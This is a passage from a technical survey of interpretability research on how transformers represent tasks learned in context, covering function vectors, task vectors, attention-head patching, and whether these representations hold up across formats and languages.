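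To compare attention with content, the researchers extracted function vectors under four conditions. They took the keys and search vectors, which determine attention, from a run with the links either intact or cut, and did the same separately for the values, which hold the content. Let F(a, c) be the accuracy of the resulting vector when injected, with a = 1 if attention comes from the intact run and c = 1 if the content does. The contribution of attention is its average benefit over the two kinds of content:

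φ(attention) = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

For example, suppose accuracy is 40% with neither attention nor content, 60% with attention only, 45% with content only and 70% with both. Attention adds 20 points without content and 25 points with it, so its contribution is the average, 22.5 points. The same calculation for content gives 7.5 points, and the two contributions add up to the total gain of 30 points.

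The experiment covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and order. Changes in attention contributed at least 5 points in 146 of them, and changes in content did so in 56. Content reached that level without attention in only three. Contextualization therefore improves the function vector mainly by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to. Changes in content sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

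On ordinary tasks, neither contribution reached 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations. Bakalova and colleagues saw large losses on ordinary capitals and capitalisation prompts, but they measured the model's own answers, whereas the follow-up injected the function vector into a new prompt with an undisturbed query. The results with one demonstration suggest that the links between positions also help the model to encode the query. If so, cutting them can damage the answer without damaging the function vector, which could explain the difference.

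Heads that favour informative demonstrations could also favour a wrong one, because it may clearly indicate a single incorrect rule. Jiao and colleagues put one wrong demonstration among several correct ones and detected both rules with probes in the early and middle layers. In the late layers, the incorrect rule gained probability even though most of the demonstrations contradicted it. Disabling a small number of heads that they linked to the problem improved performance by over 10%.

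### What this does to the dispute

The single-location and distributed accounts can describe the same process at different layers. In the lower layers, the answer positions hold separate pieces of information about the task, as in the distributed account. Function-vector heads in the middle layers then add these pieces together at the final position, and the result resembles the single vector in the single-location account. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that local vectors work best at earlier layers than global ones. Experiments on an early layer and a middle layer could therefore support different accounts, even with the same model and prompt.

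Researchers still disagree about whether the pooled vector keeps everything the answer needs from the demonstrations. A close fit to a weighted sum doesn't settle this, because a sum can discard information. In the worked example, you can't tell from (0.77, 0.23) which verbs the prompt contained. This loss doesn't affect the past-tense task, but it would impair a model that needs to compare the query with individual demonstrations. The injection test doesn't settle the question either, because it compares the rebuilt vector with the actual function vector, which may be incomplete.

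The single-location account also requires that the vector not depend on the query. With S for the demonstrations and x for the query, the pooled vector could take either of two forms:

v = Σ wᵢ(S) vᵢ or v = Σ wᵢ(S, x) vᵢ

If the weights and the separate vectors depend only on the demonstrations, v can act as θ and serve any query. If the weights also depend on x, the model mixes the vectors differently for each query. Bakalova and colleagues' swaps of keys and search vectors support the first case, at least for their five tasks. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tested ambiguous prompts by computing the search vector from a prompt with either a different query or unrelated demonstrations. On most tasks, a different query mainly changed the total attention to the demonstrations, while unrelated demonstrations changed how the heads divided attention among them. Capitalisation was the exception,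 because the query had more influence on that division.

With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the answer depends much more on the query. The lookup that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found in Qwen3-4B involves about ninety heads, which copy the labels whose class matches the query's. The researchers ran the model on a query from the other class, then copied the outputs of two heads that encode the query's class into the original run. This alone produced 40% of the effect of changing the query. The lookup mostly brings the current query's label to the final position. That label would be wrong for a query of the other class, so the model combines the demonstrations into one answer without using a vector that would work for every query.

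Even a vector that is independent of the query may be able to encode only simple rules. In the simplified transformers studied in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, and it works like a single demonstration when inserted into a new prompt.

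## Which rules are too complex for a single vector?

If a task vector works like a single demonstration, it should fail on any rule that one demonstration cannot convey. Dong and colleagues made this prediction in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* and tested it on language models. They and others have found tasks that a model can perform from demonstrations but not from a single vector.

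A single vector can fail to make the model follow a rule for three reasons. The vector may have too little capacity, so no choice of entries would make the later layers apply the rule. The extraction method may miss something a better method would have captured. Or the model may never combine the demonstrations into one vector, even though one vector could hold the rule. The first and third reasons would support the distributed account, but poor extraction is a fault of the experiment.

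### A merged demonstration

The theory concerns simplified transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into shares of a total. Dong and colleagues trained them on linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden matrix W, the demonstrations are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = W xᵢ, and the model must predict the answer for a new x. The best single-layer model in effect estimates the matrix as

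Ŵ = (y₁x₁ᵀ + ... + yₙxₙᵀ) / n

and answers Ŵx. The product yxᵀ is a matrix that takes any vector z to y multiplied by the overlap xᵀz. The estimate is what one step of gradient descent would give, starting from a matrix of zeros.

To imitate the arrow in "hot → cold", they put an empty token between each x and its y. They proved that training can settle where the first layer fills each arrow position with a weighted sum of the demonstrations:

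x̄ = β₁x₁ + ... + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + ... + βₙyₙ

In a new prompt containing only a query, the later layers treat the pair (x̄, ȳ) as one demonstration, so their estimate is ȳx̄ᵀ. In the trained linear models, the inserted vector did about as well as one real demonstration. This idea was first called the Linear Combination Conjecture and was renamed "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the 2026 conference version.

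These models had the same error whether or not they were trained with arrow tokens. The arrow vectors become useful only when tokens randomly drop out during training, because they then serve as spare copies of the demonstrations. The theory therefore explains how a task vector could form, but gives little reason to think that a model needs one.

### Why one demonstration cannot swap two directions

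Consider a rule that swaps the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One demonstration maps x₁ = (1, 0) to y₁ = (0, 1), and the other maps x₂ = (0, 1) to y₂ = (1, 0). Written row by row, y₁x₁ᵀ is [0 0; 1 0] and y₂x₂ᵀ is [0 1; 0 0]. Merging the demonstrations with equal weights gives x̄ = ȳ = (1, 1).

| Map | Matrix | Sends (1, 0) to | Sends (0, 1) to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | [0 0; 1 0] | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
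| Second demonstration | [0 1; 0 0] | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sum of the two maps | [0 1; 1 0] | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Merged demonstration | [1 1; 1 1] | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The sum performs the swap, but the merged demonstration gives both inputs the same answer, halfway between the two correct ones. This happens because (y₁ + y₂)(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ expands to the two correct products plus y₁x₂ᵀ and y₂x₁ᵀ, which pair each answer with the wrong input.

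Whatever its weights, a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors only if they are equal or opposite. Such a matrix has the form yxᵀ, so all its outputs are multiples of y. If it sends a to b and b back to a, then a and b lie on the same line, so b = ca for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies a by c², and this must return a, so c is 1 or −1.

The limit on a rule's complexity comes from how the later layers read the vector, not from the vector's length. A vector with four entries can hold every entry of a 2-by-2 matrix, but the later layers would need a way to extract them.

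### The test on language models

Dong and colleagues looked for the same limit in LLaMA-7B by combining tasks with their inverses. In the case-swapping task, for example, the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" should give "d". Each input still has only one right answer. The table compares using ten demonstrations with using a task vector taken from such a prompt.

| Task | Vector, each direction alone | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
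|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% and 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% and 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% and 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 78% and 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and French | 84% and 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying | – | 100% | 98% |

On case swapping, the vector usually led to the right letter but in either case, as expected from a merged demonstration. The French result is less informative because the model does poorly even with demonstrations. The paper connects the two exceptions to the theory by matching copying with equal vectors and antonyms with opposite ones. But antonyms may be easy for another reason. "Give the opposite" is one familiar relation that works in both directions, whereas case swapping requires the model to check the input and then choose between two operations.

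The rank argument can't be the whole explanation. If every output were a multiple of one vector, the model could predict at most two different letters, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Yet the vector for plain uppercase reached 91% across the alphabet. A transformer can do this because the residual stream carries the query forward, and later layers only have to add a change to it.

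The same route would make case swapping possible with a rank-one map. Suppose the lowercase form of a letter is ℓ + u and the uppercase form is ℓ − u, where u has length 1 and is at right angles to ℓ. The formula

x − 2u(uᵀx)

turns each form into the other for every letter, and what it adds to x is a rank-one map. To get this map by merging demonstrations, the model would have to give lowercase and uppercase inputs weights of opposite sign. In the theory, the weights depend only on position. So the results fit the idea that the model blends the demonstrations without regard to their direction, but they don't show that one vector is too small for the rule.

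A second experiment, on LLaMA-13B, compares the vector with one real demonstration.

| Task group | One demonstration | Vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70% | 69% |
| Algorithmic | 74% | 86% |
| Translation | 58% | 74% |
| Word forms | 56% | 85% |
| Both directions combined | 45% | 51% |

The vector matches or beats a real demonstration in every group, which is presumably why the demonstration is called "representative" in the later name. Accuracy on the combined tasks was 67% with four real demonstrations, 70% when a task vector was also patched in at the last arrow, and 73% when a separate vector was patched in at each of the five arrows. The theory predicts an improvement, since several merged demonstrations can supply a map of higher rank. But a gain of two or three points is small if the rank of a single vector was the main obstacle.

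### When small transformers form a task vector

A model may not store a rule in a single vector even when the rule would fit in one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on three kinds of function. In the main kind, the answer is a weighted sum of six input numbers, so six weights define the rule, and they fit easily in the model's 64-entry residual stream.

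Whether a task vector formed depended on the prompt format. In the format that worked, the prompt began with a placeholder token, followed by alternating inputs and answers with no separators. Copying the state at an answer position to the placeholder in a prompt with only a query gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. That result used 50 demonstration prompts per function, and with only one prompt the vector did no better than guessing. When an arrow separated each input from its answer, none of four extraction methods produced a usable vector.

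This conflicts with the linear-transformer theory, in which the task vector forms at the arrow. The two models differ in several ways, including the kind of attention and how they encode positions. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models use the arrow because they learned its meaning from ordinary text, whereas in their own models it was only a placeholder. In the format that worked, the attention patterns look like a running update in which each answer position attends to the previous answer position, and each new input attends to the answer position just before it.

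Depth mattered as well. In a three-layer model the vector formed in the second layer. In deeper models trained on the same functions, no single layer held a vector that worked well, and with five or six layers the results were close to guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can work out the answer directly from all the demonstrations, and so has less need to store the rule on the way. Two of their other results fit this:

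- Limiting attention to the last three, five or seven tokens made the task vector more stable but in-context learning slightly worse. A model that can't look back at old demonstrations has to carry a summary forward.
- Widening the residual stream made task vectors weaker on the regression tasks. On a task with nine possible rules for turning one number into another, it made them stronger.

They also added a term to the training loss that rewards the model for answering correctly from one vector at a chosen layer. Given only a vector, an ordinary eight-layer model did almost no better than guessing. With the extra term, the model did nearly as well from the vector as from demonstrations, provided the chosen layer was not one of the first. Its ordinary in-context learning was about as good as before. The architecture and the task were the same, so the ordinary model failed because it had not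 learned to put the rule in one vector, not because the rule could not fit.

### Recognising trained rules and inferring new ones

In the regression experiments, every prompt can have a new rule. Two studies from 2026 instead varied how many rules a small transformer saw in training, and found that it handles memorised rules differently from new ones.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses Markov chains, random sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states, and its rule is a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. The model reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state. There are no separate demonstrations, but each pair of neighbouring states, such as a 3 followed by a 7, is a small piece of evidence about the rule.

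With few chains in the training data, the two-layer model learned to recognise which chain it was seeing. It turns each neighbouring pair into a vector λ, averages these over the sequence, and combines the average with the current state sₙ:

φ = average of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The task vector, φ, is found in the output of the second attention layer. When φ was copied from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the model predicted according to B's table. Linear decoders could recover the probability of each trained chain from φ more readily than they could recover the transition probabilities. So φ identifies a stored rule, and the second feed-forward network supplies that rule's transition probabilities. This clearly fits the single-location formula, because the same φ works for every current state.

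For chains absent from training, the model used an induction head. If the current state is 3, the head looks up only what has followed 3 earlier in the sequence, so the final position never holds the rest of the transition table. The model can therefore follow the whole rule without storing it all in one place.

Which mechanism the model learned depended on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, it memorised them. With more, it formed an induction head first, though longer training could still make it switch to memorising up to an estimated 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower boundary as the result of a race between the two mechanisms, since slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled that boundary. The upper boundary looks like a capacity limit. In a reduced model, it grew roughly exponentially with the length of the vector φ, and removing one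 hidden layer from the network that reads φ lowered it tenfold. Adding a layer to the network that writes φ changed little, so reading φ was harder than writing it.

The reduced model had no induction head, but it could also learn to handle unseen chains from φ alone. This required many training chains and a vector with at least about 100 entries, enough for the full 10-by-10 table. So a single vector can encode a complicated new rule if later layers have learned to decode it. The full transformer, which has only 64 entries at each position, used the induction head instead.

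Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked at where the two kinds of rule sit in the residual stream. They trained separate models on rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. With three training rules, the state at each position was close to

h ≈ mean + b₁θ₁ + b₂θ₂ + b₃θ₃ + a term for the current token

where θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors and the weights b are non-negative and add up to 1. The possible mixtures form a triangle with one rule at each corner. The weights closely followed the probability that a Bayesian observer would give each rule, so a long sequence from the second die moves the state towards the second corner. Setting the weights by hand moved the predictions towards the matching mixture of rules.

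Three corners span only a two-dimensional plane, which can't represent a new six-sided die because the die has five free probabilities. To test new rules, the researchers gave three main rules 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of rare ones. With enough rare rules, the model could also handle rules it had never seen, and its states on those were nearly perpendicular to the plane. The researchers then removed either the plane or a set of directions outside it, chosen for their effect on rare rules. The table gives the rise in loss as a share of what the model had gained from reading the context, so 100% means it lost the whole benefit.

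| Training data | Plane removed: main rules | Plane removed: new rules | Other directions removed: main rules | Other directions removed: new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions outside the plane lowered the model's performance on new rules by at most 3%. The separation is therefore strong in these models, but it is between directions at one position, not between positions. The directions used for new rules encode statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die has come up. Six such frequencies fit easily in one state, so a single vector can represent a rule even when the rule is new to the model.

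Yan and colleagues also give a case with no fixed task vector. Each sequence contains one of 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, hidden among random digits. The model's state keeps changing as brackets appear. The whole bracket prefix explained about 97% of the variation in the states, while the running count of open brackets explained 16 to 42%. Averaging the states for one hidden string would therefore combine states from different points in the string. The information is still at one position at any given moment, but no single vector represents the task throughout the sequence.

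In 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, states for familiar word tasks moved towards the matching task vector as demonstrations accumulated. When the researchers applied an unnatural change to the inputs or answers, the states stayed nearly at right angles to the plane of the familiar tasks, except in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers did not intervene on these models, and low overlap alone is weak evidence, because almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to a given plane.

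### Several tasks in one vector

Xiong and colleagues had already found mixtures of this kind in a language model in 2024. They took task vectors from Llama 3 8B after prompts with demonstrations of up to three tasks, such as translating a number into French, German or Italian. The vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that roughly matched the proportions of the demonstrations.

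They then blended two task vectors directly,

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

and patched in the result. The model gave substantial probability to the answers of both tasks. It also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did after mixed demonstrations, and the balance between the tasks followed λ less closely. The authors conclude that blending vectors is enough to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

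A blend of tasks encodes how likely each task is, but not when to use each one. An equal blend of "to uppercase" and "to lowercase" would give the right letter in a random case, which is close to what happened in the case-swapping test. So one vector can hold several tasks at once and still fail on a rule that chooses between them based on the input.

### Tasks with several parts

Most of these tests use one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built 3,096 tasks, with 30 examples each, from a public set of instructions such as "rewrite the sentence in the imperative". They tested Llama 3 8B with seven demonstrations per prompt. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

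On a sample of 1,000 tasks, vectors from layer 15 of the model's 32 worked best on average. Conversion, classification and analysis tasks improved clearly at that layer, while "edit" and "describe" tasks scored about the same at every layer. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often conveyed the kind of answer without the right content.

The successes included translating a sentence into French and sorting a headline into one of four topics. One task that failed was naming the type of each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark". With demonstrations, the model answered that a banana is a fruit and a pen is a writing instrument, but with the vector it only repeated the items in different orders. In another failure, it repeated a sentence instead of labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Both tasks require an answer with several parts, and the model has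 to do something new for each part.

Tikhonov and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the vector holds all the information but with too much noise, or part of the information is somewhere else. To decide between them, they had the model turn descriptions of cars into structured text such as {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. They compared the usual vector, inserted once at the arrow, with "sub-task vectors" taken from the matching places in the last demonstration's answer. For instance, the state at the colon after "color" in the demonstration replaces the state at the same colon in the new answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

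| Next token | No vector | Vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's colour | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| The word "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| The word "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The results for the words "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence of sub-tasks, because those words are the same in every demonstration and the copied state may just carry the next word. The results for the values are better evidence. For example, the state copied from the demonstration came just before "green", but the model had to find "red" in the new description, so the state must have conveyed something like "now give the colour".

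The comparison is uneven, however, because each sub-task vector goes in immediately before the token it is meant to produce, while the usual arrow vector goes in once, before the answer begins. When Todd and colleagues tested their function vector on longer text, they added it again at every new token. Tikhonov and colleagues did not report doing this with the arrow vector, so it may have held information that the model could no longer use several tokens later.

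The experiment shows that states at different points in an answer play different roles. This is compatible with a weaker single-location account, in which the model pools the demonstrations again before each token and gets a different vector each time. There is also evidence that one vector can hold several parts of a task. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) found that in models that read both images and text, the vector for a complex visual task was close to the sum of the vectors for its sub-tasks.

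### Capacity, extraction or pooling?

A failed patch doesn't show which of the three causes is responsible, because it tests only one of the many vectors that could have been inserted. Training a vector directly is a better test of capacity, because if some trained vector makes the model follow the rule, then one vector is enough for that model. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) trains vectors this way and reports better performance than extraction gives. Success with a trained vector can rule out a lack of capacity, but it doesn't show that the model pools, because the model may never produce such a vector itself.

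The measure of success also matters. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that task accuracy is only an indirect guide to the quality of an extraction method. They propose comparing the model's whole output distribution under the vector with its distribution under demonstrations. In the case-swapping task, this would distinguish a vector that leaves the model's probability split between "d" and "D" from one that shifts it to unrelated words.

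Poor extraction and a lack of pooling are more plausible causes of the failures on the word-length rule and the other categorisation tasks than limited capacity, which is an unlikely explanation for rules this small. The length rule has only 20 versions, from ten possible cut-offs and two ways of assigning the labels. Gibson and colleagues' model, with a 64-entry residual stream, formed clearly separate task vectors for 64 different chains, and LLaMA-7B has 4,096 entries at each position. The later layers must also be able to use the vector, and the best evidence that they can is that an averaged global vector worked for comparing two numbers in Vicuna-7B.

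Pooling is harder to rule in or out. Yang and colleagues' deeper models had ample room for a six-number rule but did not pool it when they could attend to every demonstration. Gibson and colleagues' model read only the relevant row of a new table, though it was probably too small to hold the full table in one vector. In both studies, the models could answer the query without first storing the whole rule, and so can a language model with a few short demonstrations in its prompt.

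## Does the representation survive a change of format or wording?

A vector that makes a model give antonyms could encode the relation "opposite" or something narrower, such as "opposite, given as the letter of a multiple-choice option". To tell these apart, researchers have to vary everything except the rule.

Opiełka and colleagues did this with seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. They wrote 50 prompts per relation in each of the three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice with a letter as the answer). They ran these 1,050 prompts on two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

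### Two ways to choose attention heads

The researchers first identified function-vector heads by patching, averaging the results over all the formats. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to find heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation. RSA does not use the model's answers.

For each head, they recorded the output at the final position of every prompt and computed the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts. They also marked each pair 1 if the prompts had the same relation and 0 if not. The head's score is Spearman's ρ between these two lists, which compares rankings, so it is high when the pairs marked 1 are also the most similar. They computed a second score the same way, but marked pairs 1 if the prompts had the same question type. The table calculates both scores for two heads and four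 prompts, using invented similarities.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Same question type | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open / antonym, multiple-choice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plural, open / plural, multiple-choice | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Antonym, open / plural, open | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice / plural, multiple-choice | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Antonym, open / plural, multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
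| Antonym, multiple-choice / plural, open | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Score for relation** | | | 0.83 | 0 |
| **Score for question type** | | | 0 | 0.83 |

RSA would select head A. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest relation scores. It has the same form as a function vector but comes from different heads.

The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by RSA had none in common in three of the models, and one in common in the fourth. Longer lists overlap more. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 100 would share about ten heads, but the top 100 by patching and the top 100 by RSA shared 28. In the 70B version, which has 5,120 heads, two random sets would share about two, and the top 100s shared six. So a head that ranks high on one list is more likely than most to rank high on the other.

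### How different are the function vectors?

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation. Concept vectors from the same question type averaged only 0.55, and their similarity depended mainly on the relation. The function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts required a word instead of a letter as the answer, so the letter answers did not cause the grouping.

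Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that no format-independent relation is linearly accessible in them. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the angles. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, with all the different parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarities are then

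- same format, different relation: 9/10 = 0.9
- same relation, different format: 1/10 = 0.1

These values are similar to the measured ones, even though the relation part is identical in every format and a linear probe could decode it. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would reveal such a part.

Their own patching results suggest that some task information carries over between formats. They copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with a disrupted relation, and the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. Copying from French into English raised it by 41 points, but copying from either open-ended format into multiple-choice prompts raised it by only one or two. For every direction of copying, the five most effective heads included some function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads.

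### Steering with "salty"

To see what each kind of vector does, the researchers wrote prompts with three English antonym pairs, then two English-to-French translations, then a query. A model normally continues with the second task. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector at the final position. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

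| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore encoded the antonym relation, but it also encoded the language. The multiple-choice function vector mainly encoded the bracket that precedes the answer letter.

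Across relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when their format matched the test prompt. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source format. The team used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the vector strength, so "salty" is a favourable example.

Some of the concept vector's stability may also come from the prompt, which already contains English antonyms. A follow-up test used prompts that alternated Spanish antonyms with translations into English. In this test, concept vectors from English prompts promoted the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector apparently strengthens the antonym relation, while the prompt determines the language. Consistent with this, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained a query without demonstrations. They can strengthen a relation already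 in the prompt, but unlike function vectors, they can't induce the task without demonstrations.

### Instructions instead of demonstrations

A larger change is to replace the demonstrations with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* looks for the heads that matter for instructions. As with ordinary function vectors, the method restores one head at a time, but it replaces the shuffled demonstrations with text that does not help with the task, such as a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for a different task.

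As mentioned earlier, the resulting vectors work well in prompts with only a query: on about 50 tasks, they raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations had only seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. (Two random sets of 20 in the larger models would share fewer than one.)

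Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which is consistent with their carrying different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector. The researchers also built mixed vectors, taking the heads from one kind of prompt and their average outputs from the other. Heads chosen for instructions still worked fairly well with outputs from demonstrations, while the reverse combination mostly did worse. This suggests that the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations. The researchers say their results can't rule out a common representation that function vectors miss.

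Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate by decoding each attention head's output into its ten highest-scoring words, as Hendel and colleagues had done with whole task vectors. On antonym prompts, some heads gave "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than answer it. A head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B gave "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts asking who makes a product. Yang, Li and colleagues call these lexical task heads.

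The researchers tested 17 tasks with demonstrations and with instructions, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads appeared with both kinds of prompt. A head counts as lexical if one of its ten words is on a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of prompts, which is a generous definition. But patching showed that the heads' outputs affect the model's answers. The researchers averaged these outputs over many prompts, scaled them up, and copied them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not help.

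For many of these tasks, the words describe the kind of answer as much as the relation. "Cities" narrows the answer to a city without specifying which one. The currency control doesn't separate the two explanations, because its answers are of a different kind. "Opposite" is better evidence of an encoded relation, since antonyms don't form a category of words. The method also requires a task with a name, and no single word describes "1 if the word has more than five letters". The authors note that they tested only tasks with simple descriptions.

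### How the two findings fit together

One study found mostly different heads for instructions and demonstrations, and the other found mostly the same ones. Both include the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. The first study ranked heads by their effect on the answer, averaged over tasks, while the second selected heads separately for each task by the words their outputs favour. Yang and colleagues found little overlap between their heads and the top 20 function-vector heads.

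The results are compatible if the model uses several groups of heads at once. Some would represent the task in much the same way for both kinds of prompt, and others would depend on how the prompt presents the task. The lexical heads can't be the whole mechanism, because they recover only 10% of performance on some tasks.

Wording may matter so much in practice partly because a poor prompt activates the same encoding as a good one, but too weakly. Accuracy on the same antonym queries can differ by a factor of four between prompts. The lexical heads produced stronger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly than on prompts that it got wrong, and scaling up their outputs fixed some of the failures. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active lexical heads or the strength of their outputs rose with accuracy as the researchers added demonstrations.

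A prompt can also activate the encoding of a competing rule. Yang and colleagues asked the model to pick the even number from a pair. With the demonstrations [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it was right 94% of the time. When the second demonstration was [4, 3] → 4 instead, the rule "pick the first number" also fit both demonstrations. Accuracy on queries where the two rules disagree fell to 0%, and the heads associated with "first" became more active.

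### Different labels and languages

Before these studies, Tao and colleagues tested whether a model works out an answer separately from putting it into words. They used the patching test described earlier, copying from prompts with the labels "true" and "false" into prompts with labels such as "cat" and "dog". In Gemma-7B, copying in layers 1 to 17 usually left the recipient's answer unchanged. In layers 18 to 20, at least 70% of the answers switched to the donor's answer, expressed in the recipient's labels, for nearly every pair of labels. In later layers, the model increasingly gave the donor's own label, "true".

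The pattern was similar in three other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and on film reviews and news topics as well as sentence pairs. The authors propose that the model first computes an answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then translates it into the prompt's labels.

Alternatively, the copied state might hold only the donor's query, leaving the recipient to compute the answer. To test this, the donor was given a different task from the recipient's, such as a simple judgement about the words in the two sentences, so that the expected answer depended on a task defined only in the donor's prompt. The success rate rose at about the same layers, though it varied more. The copied state must therefore contain at least a partly computed answer, though not necessarily the rule.

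Translation tests the rule more directly. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, made function vectors from demonstrations of English words with their French, German or Spanish translations, in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. When they added each vector to prompts with a single English word, the right translation moved up in the model's ranking of next words in all ten languages they tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. For "password", the vector in a Llama model raised Spanish "contraseña" the most, but also raised the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words. Removing the vector's direction made translation worse across languages and changed general benchmark scores by at most one or two points.

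Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads for each language pair were also the same for all pairs. The vector thus seems to encode "translate" more than "translate into French". But the target language is part of the rule in the demonstrations, so this abstraction leaves out a detail that the model needs. Opiełka and colleagues similarly found that function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed their larger models towards French translations almost as strongly as those from French prompts. A general signal for "foreign word" might account for part of both results, although it would not pick out the correct translation. The ranking measure is also lenient, as Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge, because a word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from being the answer.

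*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to emotion detection. It reports that each model has a stable range of heads for building effective vectors, and that this range is consistent across languages. *Beyond Language* (2026) tested a greater change of form, expressing 18 concepts in ordinary language, code and mathematical notation and checking whether a probe could identify them across forms. The probe reached 60% accuracy in Mistral-7B, against 5.6% for guessing. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

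### Measuring abstraction by geometry

A probe can decode a rule perfectly from a model's state even if the model encodes that rule differently for each word. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses two stricter measures from neuroscience.

The task has four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq", and two possible responses, left and right. A hidden context determines which response is correct for each word. The context occasionally switches without warning, which changes the correct response for all four words at once. The prompt lists every past trial with its outcome. After one error, a model that has inferred the switch can respond correctly to the other three words immediately, whereas a model that has learned each word separately has to make a new mistake for each one.

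The two measures test whether the context has the same representation for every word.
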